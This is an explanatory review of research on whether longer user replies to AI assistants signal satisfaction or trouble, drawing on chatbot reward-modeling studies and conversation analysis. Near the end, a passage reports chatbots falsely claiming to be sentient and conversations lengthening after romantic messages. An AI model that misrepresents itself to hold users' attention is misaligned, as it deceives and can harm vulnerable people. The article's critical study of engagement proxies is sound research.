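# Do longer user replies signal satisfaction or trouble in assistant dialogue?

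## How reply length came to be used as a measure of assistants

Reply length is the number of words a person writes back after an AI assistant answers. Chatbot developers have used it, along with several related counts, as a sign that the person liked the answer, because writing a lot takes effort and people put effort into things that interest them. People also write long replies to explain what an assistant got wrong.

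Suppose four people ask an assistant what to do with stale bread, and all get the same recipe for bread pudding. One writes "thanks" and another writes "what?" A third writes: "No, I said I can't have dairy, and this has milk, butter and cream in it. I also asked for something without an oven because mine is broken. Please give me a recipe I can make on the hob instead." The fourth writes: "My grandmother used to make this every Sunday and I had completely forgotten about it. I made a batch tonight, my kids finished the whole dish before I sat down, and my youngest has already asked for it again tomorrow."

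The correction and the story are each exactly 40 words long, so a word count distinguishes them from "thanks" and "what?" but not from each other. The user who said thanks and the user who told the story were satisfied with the recipe, meaning they judged that the assistant's turn served them. The other two had trouble, meaning a problem of hearing, understanding, correctness or acceptance that the assistant's turn caused. The short pair and the long pair therefore each contain one success and one failure. Real replies may not split so evenly. If nine in ten long replies were happy stories, counting words would still be useful, but we need evidence to know whether they are.

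### Why developers look in the logs

The obvious alternative to measuring reply length is to ask users for feedback, but most don't give it. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied about 36,000 turns between 372 Google developers and an in-house coding assistant, and found that the developers had pressed thumbs up or thumbs down on 0.6% of them. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, a benchmark built from the logs of a Chinese assistant, found 65 dislikes in 40,000 sessions, or 0.16%. They attribute this to the fact that pressing the button does almost nothing for the task the user is busy with. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that users of Meta's assistant put a heart on roughly one message in a thousand.

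Asking users aloud for a rating works better, but it also has problems. In 2017 Amazon ran the Alexa Prize, a competition in which university teams built bots for social conversation over its Echo speakers. At the end of each conversation, the device asked for a score from 1 to 5. Shalyminov, Dušek and Lemon, whose team reached the final, report in *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (2018) that users scored fewer than half of the conversations. Each score covered a whole conversation, so it didn't show which turns had gone well, and some plainly bad conversations got good scores.

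Developers have to pay people to rate answers, and those raters are not the people who wanted the answers. Conversation logs cost nothing extra. For *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) had 3.1 million human messages from about six months of public use of BlenderBot, a social chatbot from Meta.

This explains the interest in implicit feedback, which is evidence about a turn's quality taken from what users do or say next, without asking them to rate it. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" By asking for a change, the user reveals that the first plot fell short.

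### From a log to a reward

Pang and colleagues used reply length to choose a chatbot's messages. They labeled each bot turn in the log "good" if the next human message had at least k words and "bad" otherwise, trying k = 20 and k = 5. They then trained a classifier to predict the label from the bot turn and the conversation leading up to it. The classifier cannot use the human reply as input, because the bot has to choose its message before the human replies. It learns which kinds of turn people tended to answer at length, for whatever reason. Finally, the chatbot generated 20 candidate replies to each message and the classifier picked the one it scored highest, a method called sample-and-rerank.

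The classifier's score is a reward, meaning a score that training or selection pushes a model's outputs to raise. Sample-and-rerank leaves the model unchanged and uses the reward only to choose among its outputs. Han and colleagues instead adjusted the chatbot. They trained a reward model to predict whether a message would get a heart, then adjusted the chatbot to produce messages the reward model scored highly, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

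The labelling rule mislabels two of the four replies about bread pudding at either value of k. It marks the recipe as bad after "thanks" and as good after the dairy complaint. The choice of k can also change a label. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who plainly corrects the assistant by writing "I said YES or NO only". The rule counts this six-word reply as praise when k is 5 and as a complaint when k is 20.

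Pang and colleagues call reply length a "coarse proxy" and point out that a long reply might be a tirade. A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the thing one cares about. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) formalizes the gap between the two, using separate symbols for the user's true preference, the feedback in the log (a copy, a like, a share), and whether the user gave any feedback at all. The true preference never appears in the log. A user who doesn't copy an answer may have disliked it, or may have liked it but had nowhere to paste it.

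Han and colleagues suggest that a usable signal should be plentiful, correlate with long-term satisfaction, and be easy to read as positive or negative. Reply length meets the first condition, since every reply has a length. The bread pudding example shows that it fails the third. Whether it meets the second is an empirical question, but the benchmark from Hong and colleagues gives reason for caution. User complaints in it average 86 characters, while ordinary user messages in its other tasks average between 26 and 39. The gap may be smaller in raw logs, because they kept only cases that scored well on criteria such as completeness and severity, which probably favours wordy complaints. Still, a rule that treats long messages as approval would misread many of the complaints in the benchmark.

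Several newer systems use the content of a user's reply and ignore its length. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), on coding agents, treats every user message as an evaluation of the previous round. A language model labels each round as positive or negative, with a confidence level and, for negative rounds, a reason. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* uses no labels. It compares the probability the model assigns to each word of its own earlier answer before and after it is given the user's follow-up, and words that become less probable count against the answer. Hong and colleagues still mention input length, listing it among the "shallow" signals that earlier work explored.

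### Four quantities that go by the name of length

Much of the older evidence concerns some other length than the one Pang and colleagues used. There are four to keep apart:

- **Reply length**: the words in the user's next message.
- **Duration of a spoken reply**: the seconds it takes to say. A person can say the same ten words in three seconds or in eight.
- **Number of further turns**: how long the exchange goes on after the assistant's turn.
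- **Total conversation length**: everything from the greeting to the end, in turns, words or minutes.

If one user sends 3 replies of 20 words each and another sends 12 replies of 5 words each, both have written 60 words. A developer who rewards reply length will favour whatever the bot did in the first conversation, while one who rewards the number of turns will favour what it did in the second. Average reply length also depends on how it is calculated. *Unveiling the Impact of Multi-Modal Interactions on User Engagement* (2024) divides the total length of all user messages across all conversations by the number of those messages. Here that gives 120 / 15 = 8 words, because the second conversation supplies most of the messages. Averaging within each conversation first, and then across the two, would give 12.5.

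*Collecting Qualitative Data at Scale with Large Language Models* (2023), a study of a chatbot that interviews survey participants, used two separate measures of engagement, the total words a participant wrote and the time they spent. The researchers had to cap the most extreme response times, since a participant who takes ten minutes to answer may have stepped away.

Session length and number of sessions don't always rise together. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found that among the heaviest users of Zo, a Microsoft chatbot, people who had very long sessions came back for fewer of them. Lengthening each session might therefore reduce the number of visits, though the data show only a correlation.

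It matters which length a study measures. Shalyminov and colleagues, for example, used the length of the whole conversation. To choose among their bot's candidate responses, they trained one model on user ratings and another on conversation length alone. They labeled every turn with the length of its conversation, so a clumsy turn in a long conversation counted as a good one. Given enough data, the model trained on length did slightly better. It ranked a response that had drawn explicit praise above a randomly chosen one 87% of the time, though this is a fairly easy test because a random response will often be unrelated to the conversation.

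In the same study, however, conversation length correlated at only 0.11 with ratings. It correlated at 0.67 with the number of turns in which users said something positive, but also at 0.49 with the number in which they said something negative, and longer conversations have more room for both. The team knew that misunderstandings and corrections can lengthen a conversation, and they excluded the longest 5% partly because in some of them users repeated themselves over and over. None of these results concern the number of words in a single reply.

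### Social chat and task work

Reply length could mean different things depending on why a person is talking to a machine. In social chat people want the conversation itself, while in task work they want a result, such as a booked table or a fixed bug, and the conversation is the effort it takes to get it.

Developers of social chatbots have treated length as a measure of success. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a Microsoft companion bot optimised for the expected number of conversation turns per session, which averaged 23. In *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems*, Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues (2018) used the number of turns and the total duration as indicators of engagement in the Alexa Prize. They recognised that a bot's failures to understand also add turns, but judged the effect negligible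 from a random sample of conversations. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020) describes a Stanford entry in a later round of the competition that applied the idea to individual replies. Its component for trading opinions handed the conversation to another component when the user's reply had fewer than four words and contained no phrase of agreement such as "me too".

Researchers on task systems had interpreted the same numbers in the opposite way, as a cost. PARADISE, an evaluation framework from 1997, splits user satisfaction into task success and dialogue cost, and *Predicting User Engagement Status for Online Evaluation of Intelligent Assistants* (2020) notes that the cost included utterance length and number of turns. It also objects that some requests need several turns, so a high dialogue cost is not always anyone's fault. The Google logs fit the cost interpretation. Conversations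 in which developers sounded negative ran to about 10 turns, compared with 6 for positive ones and 4 for neutral ones. Neutral conversations were shorter partly because a longer conversation has more chances to include a turn that expresses feeling, but that doesn't obviously explain why negative conversations were longer than positive ones.

Social talk and requests for help can mix in one session. Zhou and colleagues show a XiaoIce user who starts by worrying about a singing competition and ends by asking for help with concert tickets. They also observe that skills for completing tasks often shorten sessions because they work. They therefore averaged session length over months, reasoning that users keep returning to a useful bot.

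Most use of today's general assistants looks closer to task work. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, with self-expression a small share. A measure that came into use with socialbots may not suit general assistants. Another problem in coding is that users paste in error logs and source code, so a 500-word reply may contain only ten words they typed.

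### What a reply responds to

Researchers who study talk between people had long had terms for how one turn answers another. Conversation analysts study recorded talk to work out how each turn shows the speaker's understanding of the one before. Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson developed conversation analysis within sociology in the 1960s, and Goodwin and Heritage (1990) survey the resulting work in *Conversation Analysis*.

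Some actions in conversation come in pairs. A greeting calls for a greeting, a question for an answer, and an invitation for an acceptance or a refusal. If the second half doesn't arrive, people notice and draw conclusions. Because a reply has to fit what came before, it shows how the person understood the previous turn. If someone replies "What?" to a recipe, it shows that they didn't understand it, even if the person who gave it thought it was clear.

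Conversation analysts use "preference" to mean a structural ranking of the possible responses to an action such as an invitation, regardless of what the speaker wants. Someone who dreads a party may still say "love to" at once, and that is the preferred response. A refusal is a dispreferred response, one that goes against the action it answers. Goodwin and Heritage report that people usually delay refusals and disagreements, open them with "well" or a token "yes, but", soften them, and explain them. When explaining a refusal, people tend to blame circumstances ("I'm working that night") rather than say they don't want to come.

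This padding adds words, which is one reason to expect bad news to run long. But the padding is part of the turn format, meaning how a response is built, and a person can perform the same action without it. For example, a bare "no" can refuse an invitation, though people tend to hear it as rude. Users may be more willing to be blunt with a machine, as Venkatesh and colleagues suggest in noting that people may not fear damaging a relationship with a bot.

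Repair means the practices speakers use to deal with problems of speaking, hearing or understanding. A speaker who says "What?" starts a repair in one word and leaves the other party to complete it. The dairy complaint is a correction, a user reply that tries to fix an error in the assistant's turn. It needs 40 words because the user does most of the repair.

Researchers and developers have interpreted long user replies in three ways. Some think people write more when the assistant's last turn pleased or interested them, so long replies show satisfaction. Others think people write more when they have to refuse, correct or explain, so long replies show trouble. A third group thinks length has no fixed meaning, and that the only evidence about the previous turn is what the reply does, such as thanking, asking, correcting or telling a story.

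## The case that longer replies show satisfaction

Writing to an assistant takes effort, and people are free to stop. Someone bored by the bread pudding recipe could have typed "ok" or closed the window. The user who wrote 40 words about a grandmother's Sunday baking gained nothing practical by it, and the simplest explanation is that they were enjoying the conversation. Walker, Harmon and colleagues (2021) apply this reasoning to whole Alexa Prize conversations in *Modeling Performance in Open-Domain Dialogue with PARADISE*. They argue that the users are volunteers, who talk at length only if the conversation engages them.

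Effort shows only that a person cares how the exchange turns out, and the user who complained about the dairy cared too. The argument also assumes that unhappy people won't bother to write, because leaving is usually easier. That holds for social chat, where a person who dislikes the bot loses nothing by leaving. It holds less well for task work, where the user still needs a recipe and may have to write a correction to get one.

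Complaints to socialbots tend to be short. Walker and colleagues give five examples from users of Athena, their Alexa Prize bot, all six words or shorter, including "i don't care" and "this is pretty boring". But their examples of compliments are just as short, so most long replies must be something other than praise or complaints.

A second argument is based on disclosure reciprocity, psychologists' term for people's tendency to reveal something personal when someone else does. Hardy, Paranjape and Manning (2021), in *Effective Social Chatbot Strategies for Increasing User Initiative*, cite a 1994 meta-analysis of this effect between people and a 2020 experiment that found it with a chatbot. They also point to back-channels, the "uh-huh" and "I see" with which a listener encourages a speaker to go on. On this account, a long, personal reply is a sign that the user has enjoyed talking to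 the bot.

If longer replies show satisfaction, people who write more should give higher ratings on average, even if some long replies come from unhappy users. Developers who reward a bot for longer user replies need a stronger claim, that a bot that gets people to write more will please them more as a result. The first claim could be true and the second false, just as diners who enjoy a meal may stay longer, even though slowing the service wouldn't make them enjoy it more.

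### Words per reply and ratings

Yu, Cohn and colleagues, whose system Gunrock won the Alexa Prize in 2018, tested the first prediction directly in *Gunrock* (2019). Using 34,432 conversations from early 2019, they fitted a linear regression of each user's rating on the average number of words in that user's replies. The average reply had about 7 words. Each additional word in a user's average was associated with a rating 0.01 stars higher on the five-star scale.

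The relationship between reply length and rating is statistically significant (p < 0.001) but tiny. Someone who averaged 17 words per reply would give about a tenth of a star more than someone who averaged 7. The reported t-value of 4.79 implies a correlation of roughly 0.03 if every conversation had a rating, or 0.06 if only a fifth did. Reply length better predicted how long people stayed, with each extra word per reply associated with 1.85 more turns.

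A defender of the view can argue that the ratings are noisy, which weakens every correlation with them, including real ones. People use the scale very differently. One of Athena's testers gave only a greeting, told the bot to stop, and then rated the conversation 5. The wording of the question also matters. Amazon recruited over 2,000 people to judge specifically how engaging the bots were, and Venkatesh and colleagues found that these judges gave lower scores than ordinary users.

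However, noise can't explain all of the weakness. Walker and colleagues trained several models to predict Athena's ratings from features of the conversation, including the median number of words in the user's replies. The best model's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.37, which means it explained only 13.5% of the variation. That correlation is low, but it is still many times the correlation for reply length alone in Gunrock. The team expected longer replies to indicate engagement, but they give no separate result for that feature.

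Other Alexa Prize teams compared ratings with the length of the whole conversation. *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020) found a correlation of 0.15 with the number of turns, and the other results are similar:

| Study | Conversations | Measure of length | Relation to rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 34,432 | Average words per reply | 0.01 stars per extra word |
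| Shalyminov and colleagues | Over 100,000 | Whole conversation | Correlation of 0.11 |
| Walker and colleagues | About 32,000 | Whole conversation | Correlation of 0.13 |
| *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* | 41,076 | Number of turns | Correlation of 0.15 |

Unlike the other measures in the table, reply length doesn't grow just because the conversation gets longer. This is an advantage because totals that grow this way can mislead. In *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot*, even the number of times a user rejected the bot's topic had a slight positive correlation with the rating. The expected negative correlation appeared only when the study used the percentage of turns that were rejections.

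Two sample conversations with Athena show how reply length could help distinguish satisfied users from dissatisfied ones when conversation length doesn't. Both lasted 41 exchanges. In one, which the user rated 5, the bot asked about comic books and the user gave answers such as "how she's like super empowering". In the other, which the user rated 1, the bot recited facts about films while the user said "no", "no", "i don't care" and "i don't care". The conversations are hand-picked illustrations, and the users were undergraduates at the team's own university.

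### Talkative people

Yu and colleagues raise the main objection to their own finding, which is that talkative people may like talking to bots. If so, they would use more words and give higher ratings whatever the bot said. The correlation would then reflect differences between users and wouldn't help identify which of the bot's turns were good.

Some evidence suggests that personality affects ratings this much. *Sounding Board* (2018), a paper on another Alexa Prize bot, reports that users' extraversion correlated with their ratings at 0.20 after controlling for the number of turns, higher than any of the correlations with length in the table. Extraverts may well use more words per reply too, although they took only slightly more turns than other users (a correlation of 0.08).

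Another of Gunrock's results has the same problem. Users who told the bot about a pet rated it 0.15 stars higher than users who said they had none. They may have enjoyed talking about their animals, as the disclosure argument predicts, but Yu and colleagues point out that pet owners may also be friendlier to socialbots in the first place.

The natural remedy is to compare each person's long replies with their own short ones. This was difficult in the Alexa Prize because Amazon assigned users to bots at random and only about 20% of Athena's users came back for a second conversation.

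Even if long replies show interest, short ones may not show boredom. In *Let's Chat*, Soper, Pacquetet and colleagues (2022) analyzed 8,650 conversations with an Alexa Prize bot and found that the median user reply was three words long, while the bot's median turn was 21. Between people, replies that short might suggest hostility or at least a lack of interest. Soper and colleagues suggest that users may keep replies short to help the bot understand them, or because they think it is the bot's job to keep the conversation going.

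The right length threshold also depends heavily on the medium. About 97.5% of replies in these spoken conversations had fewer than 14 words, so nearly every turn would count as bad under the 20-word rule from the BlenderBot experiment.

### What the bot said just before

The length of a reply also depends on what the assistant asked for. If an assistant responds to the question about stale bread with "What else do you have in the kitchen, who is eating, and does anyone have allergies?", the user may need 30 words to answer, even though the assistant hasn't helped yet. An assistant that gives a good recipe straight away may get only "thanks".

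Hardy and colleagues measured this effect with an experiment in their own Alexa Prize bot. At one point in a scripted conversation, the bot randomly gave either a statement ("Ice cream is my favorite food"), a question ("What's a food that you never get tired of eating?"), or the statement followed by the question. Across the 8,889 turns they collected for this and a related test, the average replies were:

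- **Statement alone:** 4.36 words
- **Statement and question:** 3.74 words
- **Question alone:** 3.55 words

Replies to statements were 23% longer than replies to questions, a difference of less than one word. Because the bot chose at random between statements and questions, users' talkativeness can't explain the difference.

The result goes against the common objection that bots get longer answers by asking questions. The researchers explain that they wrote their questions to elicit the name of a thing, so "pizza" was a complete answer. More open questions might get longer ones. Reply length also varied with the type of statement the bot made. Replies averaged 4.61 words after a personal opinion and 4.15 after a general remark, which fits the idea that people reciprocate. The average after an account of personal experience was 4.25, too close to the figure for general remarks to count as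 a difference.

This problem may affect a comparison of topics in Athena. Walker and colleagues ranked the topics by a score that combined the rating with the number of exchanges. When they added the average length of users' replies to the score, hobbies rose from fifth place to second, and they concluded that users found the topic very engaging. But in that topic the bot talks with people about what they do in their free time, which calls for a longer answer than whether they have seen a film. The new ranking also can't be evidence that longer replies mean more engagement, because the researchers assumed this when they added reply length to the score.

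Hardy and colleagues then removed questions from many parts of their bot, a change that affected whole conversations and so could affect ratings. Across 157,363 turns, average reply length rose from 3.77 words with all the questions in place to 4.01 with all of them removed. Average ratings fell slightly. The researchers think this was because their bot, which they hadn't designed for users who take the lead, probably handled the new kinds of reply badly.

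*Gunrock 2.0* (2020), on a later version of the Davis bot, reports a similar pattern. The bot could start a topic with an open question, such as "What do you like to do for fun?", or propose one, such as by asking whether the user liked animals. Open questions generally drew more complicated replies, such as "i like baking" rather than "yes". But for 8 of the 11 topics, conversations that began with an open question had lower ratings. Food conversations averaged 3.87 with an open question and 4.24 with a proposal. The team's explanation is that the bot has more trouble following up on a complicated reply, so users who said more were more likely to get a disappointing response.

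If that is right, a long reply could be a good sign about the bot's previous turn and still lead to a low rating because the bot responds poorly to it. Length could then still show interest, but the case for using it as a reward is weaker, because a bot that learned to draw out replies it couldn't handle would lower its own ratings. Current language models handle open-ended replies far better than these partly scripted bots, so long replies may now lower ratings less.

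An experiment by Hardy and colleagues gives the disclosure argument some support. When they replaced a third of the bot's turns in one part of the conversation with a back-channel phrase such as "I see", average replies rose from 4.11 to 4.39 words and conversations grew from 24.0 to 25.8 turns. When the bot did nothing but back-channel, replies were still slightly longer than normal, at 4.30 words, but some users began to back-channel in return or repeat themselves. People said more to a bot that seemed to listen, up to a point, but the experiment doesn't show that they liked it more.

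### Training a bot on what users write back

Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, collected ratings of individual responses, which are better for judging single turns than ratings of whole conversations. Their website let people chat with more than 40 small neural chatbots and press an up or down arrow beside any response. The team could therefore check which features of a user's reply correlated with approval of the bot's turn.

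They collected 46,061 pairs of user input and bot response and tried out 30 possible rewards, including the number of words and the number of characters in the user's answer. They then looked at which rewards were higher for responses with upvotes than for those with downvotes. Eight made it into the final reward, with these weights:

| Signal | What it uses | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment from the user | User's text | 0.10 |
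| Laughter from the user ("ha", "lol") | User's text | 0.10 |
| Similar meaning | Both sides' text | 0.15 |
| Shared words | Both sides' text | 0.15 |
| Questions from the bot | Bot's text | 0.10 |
| Positive sentiment from the bot | Bot's text | 0.10 |
| Little repetition across the conversation | Bot's text | 0.15 |
| Little repetition within a message | Bot's text | 0.15 |

Among signals based only on the user's text, Jaques and colleagues list sentiment and laughter as tracking the votes, but not word count. They also note that conversation length was no higher for upvoted responses.

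This counts against the view, because the test concerns individual turns and actual approval, but it isn't decisive. The chatbots were poor, scoring around 2 on a seven-point quality scale, and people may write at length to a confusing bot for reasons that wouldn't apply to a good one. Votes were also rare.

The team was more optimistic about word counts at first. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), an earlier paper from the project, counted the number of words users typed as a sign of engagement and included it in the combined reward. The bot that drew the most words from users in its best conversations had a lower total rating than two close variants, although the differences were within the margin of error. The paper concludes that these rewards are an imperfect proxy for people's judgements of quality.

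Both papers trained bots by offline reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to raise a reward from a fixed log and can't try out new messages on people. A model trained this way can wrongly conclude that strange messages, which never appeared in the log, would earn a high reward. To prevent this, the method maximizes

expected reward / c − D(trained bot ‖ original bot),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the trained bot's choice of words has moved from the original's, and c sets the balance between the two terms. Without the penalty, the bot produced sentences like "where did you say to me?"

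Jaques and colleagues also trained bots on one reward at a time, which tests reply length on its own. People chatted with each bot and rated it on five seven-point scales, for a maximum of 35. The bot trained to draw more words from users scored 13.7, third out of eight. The bot trained on user sentiment came first with 15.4, followed by the one trained to ask questions with 14.7. The bots trained on laughter and on the votes themselves each scored about 13.0. The 95% confidence intervals of all eight overlap, so the order could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

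The original chatbot, before this training, scored 18.6. People liked the bot rewarded for words less than the original, but this was also true of the bots trained on every other reward. The researchers suspect that the small log led their bots to repeat a narrow range of messages. The experiment gives no reason to think that rewarding reply length helped, or to single it out as harmful.

### Messages per session and coming back

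The largest success for this family of measures comes from Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on data from the app and used them to pick the highest-scoring of several candidate responses, usually four, a method called sample-and-rerank. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* reports that this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised user retention by over 30%.

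The study's "mean conversation length" is the average number of messages a user sends in a session, not the length of those messages, so "what?" counts as much as a 40-word story. To train the reward model, the researchers labeled the last response or last few responses in each conversation as unengaging and all the earlier ones as engaging. If a user wrote a long, delighted message and then left, the bot's final response would still be labeled unengaging.

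The study controlled for talkative users by randomly assigning people to different versions of the app, so each group should have had about the same share of them. It also tracked how many users were still active after 30 days. If returning is a sign that the bot served people well, these retention figures test the developers' stronger claim that a bot which gets people to send more messages will please them more.

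Irvine and colleagues compared three reward models with a version that had none. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another predicted whether the user would accept the response without regenerating it, and the third predicted both together.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in messages per session | Change in retention at 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
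| User doesn't regenerate | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Rewarding continuation made people talk longer and brought more of them back, as we would expect if sending more messages, like writing longer ones, showed satisfaction. But it improved retention the least of the rewards, even though it lengthened sessions the most. The regenerate reward, for avoiding responses that people wanted to replace, improved retention about twice as much while barely changing how long they talked. The combined reward had the highest retention, though its lead over the regenerate reward is within the margin of error.

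Session length also depends on more than what the bot says. When the team deliberately delayed responses by one second, users sent about 3% fewer messages per session, and a two-second delay reduced messages by about 6%.

Two studies of newer chatbots also examined the length of conversations rather than replies. For *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?* (2024), researchers built two Slack chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4 and had participants ask questions in conversations of 0, 3, 5 or 7 turns. Quality didn't differ drastically between the lengths, and participants had mixed reactions. This counts against the idea that making a conversation longer makes it better. It offers little evidence about whether length reveals interest, because the researchers set the length and participants couldn't show interest by continuing.

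*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) looked at conversations in which people chose how long to continue. Some participants had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots in a few months. Conversations continued, on average, more than twice as long after a message in which either side expressed romantic interest as after other messages. They also tended to run longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. These users were clearly engaged, so the effort argument is partly right about them, but a false claim can hold someone's attention without helping them.

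## The case that longer replies show trouble: findings from human conversation

Research on human conversation suggests that longer replies signal trouble, because disagreeing politely takes more words than agreeing. If a dinner guest says the bread pudding is good, another guest who agrees can say "Yes, lovely", while one who finds it soggy might say "Well, I like the flavour, but I wonder if it needed a bit longer in the oven."

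The conversation analyst Anita Pomerantz described this pattern in a 1984 study of how people respond to assessments, meaning statements that something is good or bad. People usually agreed promptly and plainly, but delayed and softened their disagreements.

Speakers know this pattern well enough to act on it. Kendrick and Torreira (2015), in *The Timing and Construction of Preference*, reprint an example from Pomerantz in which one speaker asks whether a place has a good cook. After 1.7 seconds of silence, the same speaker tries "Nothing special?", and the other says no, everybody takes turns. The silence suggested bad news, so the first speaker reworded the question to make "no" the agreeable answer. The other speaker could then answer without disagreeing and had little to soften.

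One argument for treating long replies as a sign of trouble is that a user who has to reject an answer needs extra words to soften and explain the rejection, while a satisfied user can just write "thanks".

The argument depends on disagreement being awkward, which it isn't always. Plug (2009) points out in *On tempo in dispreferred turns* that people treat disagreement as the preferred response in some contexts. For example, if a cook says "this came out terribly", a guest can easily reply "no, it's delicious" but has to be careful when agreeing.

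Plug also found that in 76 awkward responses from recorded Dutch conversations, speakers usually said the disagreeing part more slowly than the turn they were answering. A disagreement can therefore take longer to say without containing more words, so the length of a spoken reply in seconds can mislead.

### Two invitations in one telephone call

Conversation analysts often illustrate the pattern with two invitations from a single telephone call, both of which Kendrick and Torreira reprint. Rose first asks Bea, "Why don't you come and see me sometimes?" Bea answers "I would like to", which is four words, and starts before Rose has finished. Later Rose invites Bea over for coffee that same morning, and Bea refuses in about 30 words, not counting hesitations and repeated words:

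| Part | Bea's words | Word count | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preface | "Well" | 1 | Warns Rose that a simple yes isn't coming |
| Appreciation | "that's awfully sweet of you" | 5 | Shows that Bea welcomes the invitation |
| Refusal | "I don't think I can make it this morning" | 9 | Turns the invitation down, softened by "I don't think" and limited to "this morning" |
| Explanation | "I'm running an ad in the paper" and "I have to stay near the phone" | 15 | Blames circumstances, so that Rose doesn't think Bea would rather not come |

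Bea could have refused with "I can't". Her explanation alone takes up half of the turn, and the refusal doesn't begin until the seventh word. Rose doesn't wait in silence, though. Kendrick and Torreira measured only 151 milliseconds between the end of the invitation and Bea's first sound. The wait for "that's", the first word after the preface, was 767 milliseconds.

Because Bea gave both replies, her general talkativeness can't explain the difference between them. This kind of comparison within one person was hard to make with users of the Alexa Prize bots. However, the two invitations also differed. The first named no day, so accepting it committed Bea to nothing, while accepting the second might have required her to say when she would arrive. The example became famous because it shows the contrast so clearly, so we can't use it to estimate how often refusals are longer than acceptances.

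Bea's refusal also doesn't necessarily mean that Rose's invitation was a bad one. A refusal shows a kind of trouble, a problem with accepting what the previous turn proposed, but Rose did nothing wrong, and Bea might have enjoyed the coffee. Similarly, a user who turns down an assistant's offer to draw up a shopping list may have been happy with the recipe before it.

### A few extra words in an answer

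A few extra words can also carry meaning. *Grammar in Everyday Talk*, by Thompson, Fox and Couper-Kuhlen, grew out of an inquiry into the difference between short and long answers to wh-questions (questions that begin with words like "who", "where" and "when"). Their example is "Germany" versus "he was from Germany".

Two of the three had found in 2010 that speakers of American English used a phrase such as "Germany" when they were simply answering, and a full clause when there was some trouble with the question or the exchange it belonged to. A phrase relies on the grammar of the question, so it fits smoothly into what the questioner was doing, while a clause can stand alone, which lets the speaker keep some distance from the question.

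For example, suppose an assistant asks "Which operating system are you using?" A user who has no problem with the question can write "Windows". A user who already gave this information might write "I'm using Windows", perhaps in irritation. But the difference is only two words, and plenty of people type full sentences out of habit. Thompson and colleagues say the shortest form is the usual, trouble-free response in some situations but not all.

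Danish speakers seem to choose between phrases and clauses for a different reason. In 98 answers from 18 recorded conversations, they tended to use phrases when a question followed up on the current topic and clauses when it opened a new one. In one recording, two colleagues had run out of things to say. After four seconds of silence, one asked the other where he lived, and he answered with a full sentence. Nothing was wrong with the question, and the longer answer suited the start of a new topic.

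Danish speakers can use a clause to deal with trouble too. One girl offered a friend cake from her freezer and then remembered that it needed buttercream, which she believed her friend disliked. When the friend asked what kind of cake it was, she answered with a clause, which helped her back out of the offer. But neither form is by itself a sign of trouble in Danish. A developer who learned from American conversations that full clauses signal trouble would misread many ordinary Danish answers.

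### Why "huh?" is so short

Trouble does not always make replies longer. The worst misunderstandings often produce the shortest replies, because a person who has understood nothing may have nothing to say except "huh?"

Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, studied informal conversations in 12 languages, including English, Mandarin, Siwu (spoken in Ghana) and Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours of conversation, they found 2,053 cases in which someone signalled a problem with hearing or understanding what another person had just said. That is about one every 1.4 minutes. They found the same three main types in every language:

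| Type | Example | Average length | What the person has understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open request | "Huh?" | 3.7 characters | Possibly nothing |
| Restricted request | "Who?" | 10.4 characters | Everything except one part |
| Restricted offer | "She had a boy?" | 13.0 characters | Enough to suggest an answer |

When people ask for clarification, longer questions go with smaller misunderstandings. Someone who asks "She had a boy?" has understood nearly everything and needs only a "yeah", while someone who says "huh?" usually needs to hear the whole thing again. This is the opposite of the pattern for refusals, where the unwelcome response is longer.

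The three types also divide the work differently. "Huh?" takes almost no effort to ask and leaves the rest to the other person, while a more specific question takes more effort to ask but saves the other person some. The researchers found that people generally ask the most specific question they can, even though "huh?" would always be easier. On average, the question and the solution together were about as long as the original turn that caused the problem. In a conversation with an assistant, much of the work created by a short "what?" would therefore show up in the length of the assistant's next turn, which a count of the user's words would miss.

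If the first attempt at repair fails, people become more specific. After one open request such as "huh?", the estimated chance that the next attempt would also be open was about 17%. Replies may therefore get longer as a problem continues, which gives some support to the view that long replies show trouble. But even the most specific type of request averages only about the length of "She had a boy?", which is four words. A rule that counts only long replies as trouble would miss most of these requests. The BlenderBot rule, which labels a bot's turn bad when the user's reply is short, would catch them at either of its thresholds.

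Corrections usually need more words than the cases above, where a listener has trouble with what someone else said. In a correction, a speaker sees from the other person's response that they have been misunderstood, and explains what they meant. For example, a user asks "How do I get rid of mint?" and an assistant suggests recipes that use a lot of it. The user replies, "No, I meant how do I kill it, it's taken over the flower bed."

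The "no" rejects the assistant's interpretation, and the rest of the reply gives the right one and adds a detail that makes another misunderstanding unlikely. The user has to provide this information because only they know what they meant, which helps explain why the correction is 14 words long and "what?" is one.

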